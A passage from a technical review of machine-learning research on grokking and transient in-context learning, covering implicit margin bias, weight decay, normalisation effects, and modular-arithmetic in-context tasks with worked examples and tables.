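Soudry and colleagues proved a general version of this for linear classifiers. As the weights grow, their direction converges to the one that gives the least certain training example the largest possible margin for a given norm. Equivalently, this direction reaches a given margin on every example with the smallest norm. Later proofs cover many deeper networks in which doubling all the weights multiplies every logit by a fixed factor. In these cases, training favors the solution that is efficient in Varma and colleagues' sense.

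The theory therefore allows a network's total norm to rise while it generalises, because the relevant quantity is the network's confidence relative to its norm. But the preference acts slowly. The distance from the best margin shrinks in inverse proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it. Varma and colleagues speculated that this effect adds to that of weight decay, which would explain why grokking takes longer as λ falls but still happens when λ is zero.

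### Why doesn't the same preference preserve in-context learning?

This reply creates a problem for their conjecture about transience. If gradient descent favours more efficient solutions even without weight decay, and in-context learning is more efficient than storing labels, then in-context learning should survive without weight decay, but it faded in Singh and colleagues' runs. Neither group discusses this conflict, so the possible explanations are inferences from their results and later ones.

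Nobody has measured the weight norm of in-context learning, so it may not be lower than the norm needed to store the labels in the weights. If it isn't, gradient descent would naturally make in-context learning fade. Singh and colleagues found that a moderate weight penalty preserved in-context learning, and that result would need another explanation, such as the penalty slowing the storage of labels.

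It's also possible that in-context learning has a lower weight norm but is less reliable. The proofs compare solutions by their margin on the least certain training example. If copying picks the wrong label in even a few rows because two drawings look alike, its smallest margin stays negative. Without weight decay, training would then favor storing labels despite its higher norm. Moderate weight decay would make the difference in norm matter again, and in-context learning could persist.

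Third, the preference may exist but be too weak to matter. Between one million and 50 million steps, the distance from the best margin shrinks by only about 22%. Rounding errors could also stop this process early, as *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* notes, although the training loss in Singh and colleagues' runs was still falling as in-context learning faded. Finally, the proofs may not apply, because they cover plain gradient descent and simplified versions of Adam, and transformers meet their scaling condition only approximately.

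Unreliable copying is the most convincing of these answers, because it also explains why in-context learning lasted when the matching drawing was identical to the query. Researchers could test it by measuring each solution's smallest margin on the training rows.

### Other ways of measuring size

The squared norm is only one way to measure the size of a solution, and for some problems minimising it gives the wrong solution. Suppose two unknown numbers are 0 and 5, and we know only that the first plus twice the second equals 10. Minimising the sum of their squares gives 2 and 4, whereas minimising the sum of their absolute values gives the correct 0 and 5, because it favours solutions in which some numbers are exactly zero.

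Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, studied a larger version with 100 unknowns, only five of them nonzero, and 30 measurements. With a small penalty on absolute values, their linear model fitted the measurements first and found the true values much later, as in grokking. With only a penalty on squares, the error also changed abruptly late in training, but the model never found the true values.

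They also trained networks on addition modulo 97 with penalties on the absolute values of the weights or on the nuclear norm, which favours low-rank matrices. Both penalties produced grokking, and the delay grew as the penalty weakened, as it does with weight decay. With the absolute-value penalty, the ordinary weight norm rose even as the network generalised.

The same weight norm can favour different solutions in different architectures, for example when they differ in depth. If a network represents a number *a* as the product of two weights, the smallest possible sum of their squares is 2|*a*|, so a penalty on squared weights works like a penalty on the absolute value of *a*. Notsawo and colleagues found that, even without any explicit penalty, deeper linear models could recover the solutions that such a penalty favours.

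### Comparing architectures

In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained networks on 20% of the sums in addition modulo 97, varying depth, architecture and activation function (the nonlinear step between layers). After memorising, transformers took an average of 50,800 steps to generalise, and plain feed-forward networks took 45,600. Manir and Rupa concluded that most previously reported differences between the two architectures came from the training settings. But they also trained the two with different algorithms and values of λ, choosing the settings that suited each.

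Their results show how much these settings matter. With a width of 256 and λ = 0.002, none of the five runs of four-layer feed-forward networks with the GELU activation function grokked, while two of the five ReLU runs did. When the researchers doubled the width, tripled the learning rate and reduced λ to 0.0005, all five GELU runs grokked, and the GELU networks generalised about four times as fast as the ReLU networks.

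In a smaller test by Manir and Rupa, which Truong and colleagues describe, GELU and ReLU networks grokked at the same norm, though one took nearly seven times as long as the other. The test used only one run per setting.

### Why normalisation loosens the link

Most transformers include normalisation layers, which rescale a list of numbers to a standard size. LayerNorm, for example, subtracts the average and divides by the spread, so 3, 1 and −4 come out the same as 30, 10 and −40. Multiplying all the weights that produce the list by ten therefore leaves the network's output unchanged but multiplies their norm by ten.

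In such a network, shrinking those weights still makes each training step larger relative to them, as in Arefin and colleagues' experiments with Muon. In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) argued that this relative step size, the effective learning rate, matters for grokking, and found that raising it helped networks generalise. Normalisation also explains why slingshots seemed to help Thilak and colleagues' networks. According to Barron and colleagues, each spike enlarged weights whose size didn't affect the logits, so later steps were smaller relative to those weights, as if the learning rate had fallen.

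Li, Zhou and Xu (2026), in *Weight-norm Criticality*, showed that strong weight decay can destabilise normalised networks. Halving the weights before a normalisation layer quadruples the curvature of the loss in the directions of those weights, so steps of the usual size can overshoot. They found more frequent loss spikes with stronger decay in a 187-million-parameter transformer and an image classifier. In small networks trained on handwritten digits, stronger decay caused such spikes only when the network had normalisation layers.

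The relative step size doesn't explain Truong and colleagues' results in networks without normalisation. Raising the norm from 0.85 to 1.30 times its usual value made each step about a third smaller relative to the weights, yet lengthened the time to grok almost 19-fold. Multiplying the learning rate by eight shortened that time by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.2.

They repeated the experiment on a one-layer attention network with LayerNorm. Its total norm at grokking varied by 15–17% as they changed the amount of training data. The norm of the output matrix, which comes after the last normalisation and sets the size of the logits, varied by only 3–5%. Fixing the norm of any one group of weights changed the time to grok by no more than about a factor of two. When they removed LayerNorm, the strong effect of the norm returned, as the table above shows.

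In a normalised transformer, each normalisation acts on the combined output of several layers. Scaling all of their outputs together leaves the normalised result unchanged, but scaling up one alone increases its share of that result. The norm of a circuit, whether it performs in-context learning or stores labels, is therefore meaningful only relative to the norms of the other circuits that feed the same normalisation layer. The clearest test of Varma and colleagues' conjecture would use a transformer without normalisation, provided that in-context learning still appears and then fades in it.

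## Modular arithmetic tasks that show both transitions

Grokking and transient in-context learning usually appear in different experiments, with different data, training algorithms and forms of weight decay, so it is hard to tell which differences matter. In *Learning to grok*, He, Doshi and colleagues (2024) found both patterns in one set-up. They turned modular arithmetic into an in-context learning problem and trained transformers that learned to solve unseen tasks. Some of these transformers later lost that ability.

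### Inferring a rule from examples

Every task has the form

$$z = ax + by \bmod 29$$

where the pair (*a*, *b*) defines the task and the pair (*x*, *y*) is the input. All these numbers run from 0 to 28, so there are 29 × 29 = 841 tasks and 841 inputs. The network never sees *a* or *b*. It reads a row of 32 examples of one task, each consisting of *x*, *y* and *z*, and learns to predict every *z* from what comes before it.

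He et al. trained networks on some of the tasks and some of the inputs and held back the rest of both, which gave four kinds of test row. They sorted the networks into four phases by which kinds each network answered with at least 75% accuracy.

| Phase | Training task, training inputs | Training task, new inputs | Unseen task, training inputs | Unseen task, new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution memorisation | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
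| In-distribution generalisation | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Out-of-distribution memorisation | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Out-of-distribution generalisation | Right | Right | Right | Right |

A network in the second row of the table has learned enough arithmetic to answer inputs it never trained on, but only for tasks it has stored. It uses the examples to recognise a known task, much as the retrieving networks in the Markov-chain experiments recognise a known chain. In the comparison with transience, it counts as memorising even though it generalises to new inputs.

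Networks were hard to train on many tasks at once. Without special measures, the loss usually stuck at about 3.0, compared with 3.4 for guessing. He and colleagues therefore chose tasks in sets of four that share their numbers, such as (2, 3), (2, 7), (5, 3) and (5, 7), because they expected a network to learn a task more easily if it had already learned half of it. They also included every training task equally often in each step, with the same inputs in the same order, and couldn't train the networks at all without this. Even then, a four-layer network with 256 training tasks learned six of them almost immediately and the rest later.

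### Solving an unseen task by hand

He et al. found signs of two methods in networks that solve unseen tasks. Say the hidden task is (2, 3), and the row contains the input (1, 4) with its answer, 2·1 + 3·4 = 14.

**Ratio matching** works when the new input is a multiple of an earlier one. For example, (8, 3) is 8 times (1, 4), because 8 × 4 = 32, which is 3 on a 29-hour clock. The answer is therefore 8 × 14 = 112, which is 25 on the clock. The hidden rule also gives 16 + 9 = 25, but the network finds the answer without working out *a* or *b*.

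This fails for the input (4, 9), because 4 times (1, 4) is (4, 16).

**Modular regression** combines several examples. If the row also contains the input (2, 1) with its answer, 7, then (4, 9) is twice (1, 4) plus (2, 1). The answer to (1, 4) is 14, so the answer to (4, 9) is 2 × 14 + 7 = 35, which is 6 modulo 29. The hidden rule gives the same result, 8 + 27 = 35.

Modular regression is much stronger than ratio matching. The 840 inputs other than (0, 0) fall into 30 groups, each with its own ratio of *y* to *x*. With ratio matching, one example is enough to answer only the inputs in its own group, a thirtieth of the total. If the inputs are random, the 31 examples before the last input include one with the same ratio about 65% of the time. Modular regression needs only two examples with different ratios to answer every input.

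Four-layer networks used ratio matching when the row contained very few examples. With about ten, they switched to modular regression and were nearly perfect on unseen tasks. Two-layer networks kept using ratio matching and did worse. In long rows, the four-layer networks still performed well when about 40% of the example answers were wrong, while the two-layer networks soon failed.

Both methods depend on multiplication, and the networks that solve unseen tasks multiply using the kind of circular code that other networks use for modular addition. On the 29-hour clock, every number from 1 to 28 is a power of 27, and the networks arrange the numbers in a circle by exponent. Multiplying two numbers then means adding their exponents on a 28-hour clock. For example, 2 is the 15th power of 27 and 3 is the 19th. Adding 15 and 19 gives 34, which is 6 on a 28-hour clock, so 2 times 3 is the sixth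 power of 27, which is 6.

These circles were less regular in networks trained on fewer tasks. He and colleagues found no equally clear signs of how the networks add, and they don't know what every part of the deeper networks does. So nobody has separated the generalising circuit from the memorising one in these networks, as Varma and colleagues did approximately for modular addition.

### From recognising tasks to solving new ones

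Whether a six-layer network could solve unseen tasks depended largely on the number of training tasks. Networks trained on fewer than 256 tasks learned those tasks, and could answer new inputs for them if trained on a large enough share of the inputs, but they failed on unseen tasks. Networks trained on 256 or more could solve unseen tasks too. When the arithmetic was harder, modulo 37 or 47, networks needed more training tasks to reach the same ability.

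As the number of training tasks increased, accuracy on unseen tasks rose, but accuracy on the training rows fell. This is what one would expect if the network had stopped relying on a list of known tasks, because identifying a known task is easier than working out an unknown one.

This comparison is between separately trained networks, whereas grokking happens within one run. But He and colleagues also describe a sequence within a run that resembles grokking, in which the network first learns to solve its training tasks and later, if there are enough of them, develops a solution that works for other tasks. Their phase map uses the best of three random starts, with training stopped early, so it shows where the ability appeared at some point, including at 256 tasks, but not whether it lasted.

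He et al. argue that when there are too many tasks for the network to store, it has to learn to infer the task from the examples. Nguyen and Reddy, who study labelled items, instead attribute the change to slow memorisation.

He and colleagues' results at 256 tasks support speed, rather than limited capacity, as the explanation. Their six-layer networks eventually went back to memorising, so they must have had the capacity to do so. Limited capacity could still be the explanation at 512 tasks.

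### Losing the ability again

In-context learning faded in six-layer networks trained on 256 tasks with 60% of the inputs. Accuracy on unseen tasks with new inputs rose and then fell during a run of 200,000 steps. With 512 tasks and the same share of inputs, in-context learning lasted until the end of the run.

He et al. also measured how the loss on unseen tasks changed as the row gained examples. The loss rose in networks trained on few tasks, fell in networks trained on many, and rose then fell in networks trained on a number in between. A likely reason is that a memorising network fits the row to one of its stored tasks and grows more confident in the wrong one as examples accumulate.

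He et al. took this mixed pattern as a sign that a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit compete inside the network, and they compared the fading with the transience found by Singh et al. This evidence is indirect because it comes from the network's answers rather than its circuits.

Smaller networks behaved differently:

| Layers | 256 training tasks | 512 training tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Six | Solves unseen tasks, then loses the ability | Keeps the ability to the end of the run |
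| Four | Can also lose the ability, but less severely | Keeps the ability |
| Two | Does not learn to solve unseen tasks | Solves some unseen tasks, at a large cost in training accuracy |

The paper is inconsistent about the four-layer networks. According to a caption in the main text, the fading disappears in smaller networks, but the training curves in the appendix show it at four layers. The fading went away when these networks trained on more tasks or a larger share of the inputs.

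The effect of depth makes sense if deeper networks are better at memorising. Gibson and colleagues tested a similar idea on Markov chains, using a simplified network that could only summarise the sequence and decode the summary into predictions. They measured how many chains it took before memorising stopped being better than generalising. Removing one hidden layer from the decoder cut that number tenfold, while adding a layer to the part that summarises the sequence hardly changed it. By the same logic, a six-layer network could return to memorising 256 tasks when a two-layer network could not.

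### Transience under strong weight decay

He et al. trained with AdamW at a weight decay of λ = 2.0, twice the value in most grokking experiments. At the peak learning rate of 0.00015, decay shrank each weight by 0.03% per step, which alone would halve it in about 2,300 steps. Over the whole run, decay alone would have shrunk a weight by a factor of more than a trillion, even though the learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak.

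In-context learning still faded, so strong weight decay alone does not prevent transience. Gibson and colleagues also trained with AdamW, but at λ = 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.001, which shrinks the weights about 300 times more slowly per step. In-context learning faded in their networks too.

These results don't fit well with the L2 runs on labelled images, in which a moderate penalty stopped the fading. Stronger penalties brought the decline back in those runs, but it is not a close match, since the in-weights test showed no stored labels there, whereas He and colleagues' six-layer networks ended up memorising. The uneven penalty that Nguyen and Reddy needed doesn't explain the result either, since He and colleagues applied the same λ to all the weights except those in the normalisation layers.

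But the runs don't show that weight decay is irrelevant. He and colleagues did not vary λ in the networks that showed the fading. They compared values from 0.5 to 5.0 only in two-layer networks, to find settings that trained well, and then used the chosen value at every depth. At another value, the fading might have come sooner, later or not at all.

### Is 256 below a critical number of tasks?

Weight decay could even cause the fading, if 256 tasks are too few. Varma and colleagues' critical dataset size extends naturally from examples to tasks. Storing more tasks should take more weight norm, while the norm needed to work out the task from the row should not grow with the number of tasks. Below some critical number of tasks, a model trained for long enough with weight decay should therefore end up memorising them.

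Other tasks have thresholds that look similar. According to Wurgaft and colleagues' summary of earlier work on linear regression, transformers trained on fewer than a critical number of rules behave as if only those rules exist, while transformers trained on more behave like ordinary ridge regression.

On this reading, the fading at 256 tasks is related to ungrokking, but the networks trained by He and colleagues reached the generalising solution and then lost it without any reduction in the training set.

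The dependence on the number of tasks fits this explanation, since the ability faded at 256 tasks and lasted at 512. The effect of the number of inputs in four-layer networks may also fit, depending on what the memorising circuit stores. With 60% of the inputs, 256 tasks have about 129,000 different answers, and with 80% they have about 172,000. More inputs would therefore increase the weight norm the circuit needs if it stores answers, but should make little difference if it stores only the pairs (*a*, *b*) and calculates the answers.

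The order of events is harder to explain. He and colleagues report that networks learn their training tasks first and solve unseen ones later. When the ability to solve unseen tasks then fades, the network has moved away from memorising and back again on the same data. If the two circuits have fixed efficiencies, a preference for the more efficient one can't explain both changes. One of them would have to come from learning speed, as in the competition accounts.

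Alternatively, the network might use two memorising circuits at different times. It could begin by storing answers, which requires a large weight norm, then work out the task from context, and finally use a stored list of the 256 training tasks together with the arithmetic it has learned, which might require the smallest norm of the three. This is speculation, but it is easy to check. A network that ended with such a list would still answer new inputs correctly for its training tasks, while a network that went back to storing answers would not.

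### Memorising also predicts the training rows better

Besides efficiency, memorising has a possible advantage here that it lacks in modular addition. A network that has memorised the list of training tasks can predict the early training answers in each row better than one that hasn't.

The paper does not give the size of this advantage, but it follows from the set-up. The only uncertainty in a row is which task it uses, so an ideal predictor's total loss over the row is the natural logarithm of the number of tasks that are possible at the start. For a generalising predictor, all 841 tasks are possible, and the total loss is ln 841 = 6.73. For a predictor that has memorised 256 training tasks, only those are possible, and the total is ln 256 = 5.55. After one example, the generalising predictor typically still has 29 possible tasks and the memorising one about nine. After two examples with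 different ratios, the generalising predictor can work out every remaining answer, so the whole difference arises at the start of the row.

| Training tasks | Memorising advantage per row | Average per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3.27 | 0.102 |
| 256 | 1.19 | 0.037 |
| 512 | 0.50 | 0.016 |
| 841 | 0 | 0 |

Increasing the number of tasks from 256 to 512 more than halves the benefit of memorising them and doubles how many must be stored. Under the loss–complexity trade-off, these two changes are enough to make the in-context ability last longer, so weight norm isn't needed to explain it.

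This advantage also means that λ could affect which solution prevails. Varma and colleagues' theorem covers only circuits that produce the same logits, and here the ideal solutions produce different logits early in the row. If the generalising circuit needs a smaller weight norm, the critical number of tasks should fall as λ rises.

### What the runs leave open

Several pieces of evidence are missing:

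- **Weight norm.** He and colleagues did not measure how much norm either solution needs. Their networks also contain normalisation layers, which make such a measurement harder to interpret.
- **The effect of λ.** If weight decay only sets the speed, six-layer networks trained on 256 tasks should end up memorising at any positive λ, given enough time. If λ decides the outcome, the fading should stop above some value.
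- **Time.** The runs ended at 200,000 steps. As with Markov chains just below the upper threshold, the ability at 512 tasks may only have outlasted the run.

The time limit matters when comparing the runs at 256 and 512 tasks, because doubling the number of tasks halved the training on each one. With 1,024 rows per step, each task appeared in about 800,000 rows over the run with 256 tasks and about 400,000 with 512. The curves are also rough, since He and colleagues checked unseen tasks every 1,000 steps on 16 random rows and averaged the results over three random starts.

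The closest equivalent of the ungrokking experiment would be to train a network on 512 tasks until it solves unseen ones, then continue training on a small subset of the 512. If the critical-number interpretation is right, the network should lose its ability to solve unseen tasks once the subset is small enough. Nobody appears to have tried this.

The experiment alone wouldn't show that the network had swapped one circuit for another. Gibson and colleagues' simplified network could not form an induction head. It used the same mechanism to memorise chains when there were few and to generalise when there were very many, provided its summary of the sequence was large enough to hold the whole table of probabilities. If modular arithmetic networks can also use one mechanism for both, it may make no sense to ask which of two circuits needs less weight norm.

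### Delayed generalisation without the fading

Qchohi and Rossi (2026), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, used the same tasks and six-layer design to study whether a network's uncertainty indicates when it begins to generalise. They trained on 32 to 512 tasks and 30% to 80% of the inputs, with four random starts for each combination.

Qchohi and Rossi measured epistemic uncertainty, the part of a model's uncertainty that comes from uncertainty about which weights are right. To estimate it, they drew several plausible sets of weights and compared the predictions. If one set gives 6 a probability of 1 and another gives 21 a probability of 1, the uncertainty is epistemic. If every set gives 6 and 21 equal probability, the uncertainty is aleatoric, which means it comes from the problem itself. They obtained the sets of weights either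 by fitting a range of values to the last layer of a network trained with AdamW, or by training the whole network with IVON, an algorithm that learns a range for every weight.

With both AdamW and IVON, networks trained on 256 or 512 tasks solved unseen tasks on the training inputs. Unseen tasks with new inputs were harder. Networks trained with AdamW solved them over a wider range of settings, while those trained with IVON needed to train on the largest shares of inputs. Epistemic uncertainty was high with few training tasks and dropped sharply at 256 and 512. Within a run, it peaked and then fell sharply before accuracy rose.

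To explain the delay, Qchohi and Rossi analysed a much simpler problem, Bayesian linear regression. Let ρ be the number of unknown weights divided by the number of training examples, *n*. The delay between the peak of uncertainty on the training data and the peak on new data is approximately

$$\Delta t \approx \frac{\ln\frac{1}{1-\sqrt{\rho}}}{\frac{n}{\sigma^2}\,(1-\sqrt{\rho})^2+\frac{1}{\tau^2}}$$

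where σ² is the variance of the noise in the answers, and τ² is the variance of the weights that the model assumes before it sees any data. Expecting small weights acts like an L2 penalty, so a smaller τ² corresponds to a larger λ and gives a shorter delay. This agrees with the effect of weight decay on the time to grok.

The delay occurs because the training examples vary little in some directions. The model learns those directions last, and mistakes there barely affect the training error but count fully on new data. Late in training, the error on new data is 1/(1 − √ρ)² times the training error, which is 4 times when ρ is 0.25 and 100 times when ρ is 0.81.

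Qchohi and Rossi do not report the loss of in-context learning that He and colleagues found. Their simplified model couldn't produce one, because its error on new data only falls late in training. Their transformer runs may also have been too short. At 256 tasks they trained for 100,000 steps with λ = 1, half the length and half the weight decay that He and colleagues used. They doubled the length only for 512 tasks, where He and colleagues had seen no fading. Their closer tests at 256 tasks, on the number and reliability of the examples in the row, used 80% of the inputs. A larger share of inputs had removed the fading in He and colleagues' four-layer networks.

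The study therefore confirms that networks gain in-context learning on these tasks, but provides little evidence about its loss. The two sets of runs differ in length as well as in λ, so they can't isolate the effect of λ. The study's measure of uncertainty could still help to detect the loss, since it doesn't require the correct answers. Networks trained on too few tasks had high epistemic uncertainty, so if a network trained on 256 tasks returns to recognising stored tasks, its uncertainty on unseen tasks should rise again as its accuracy falls.
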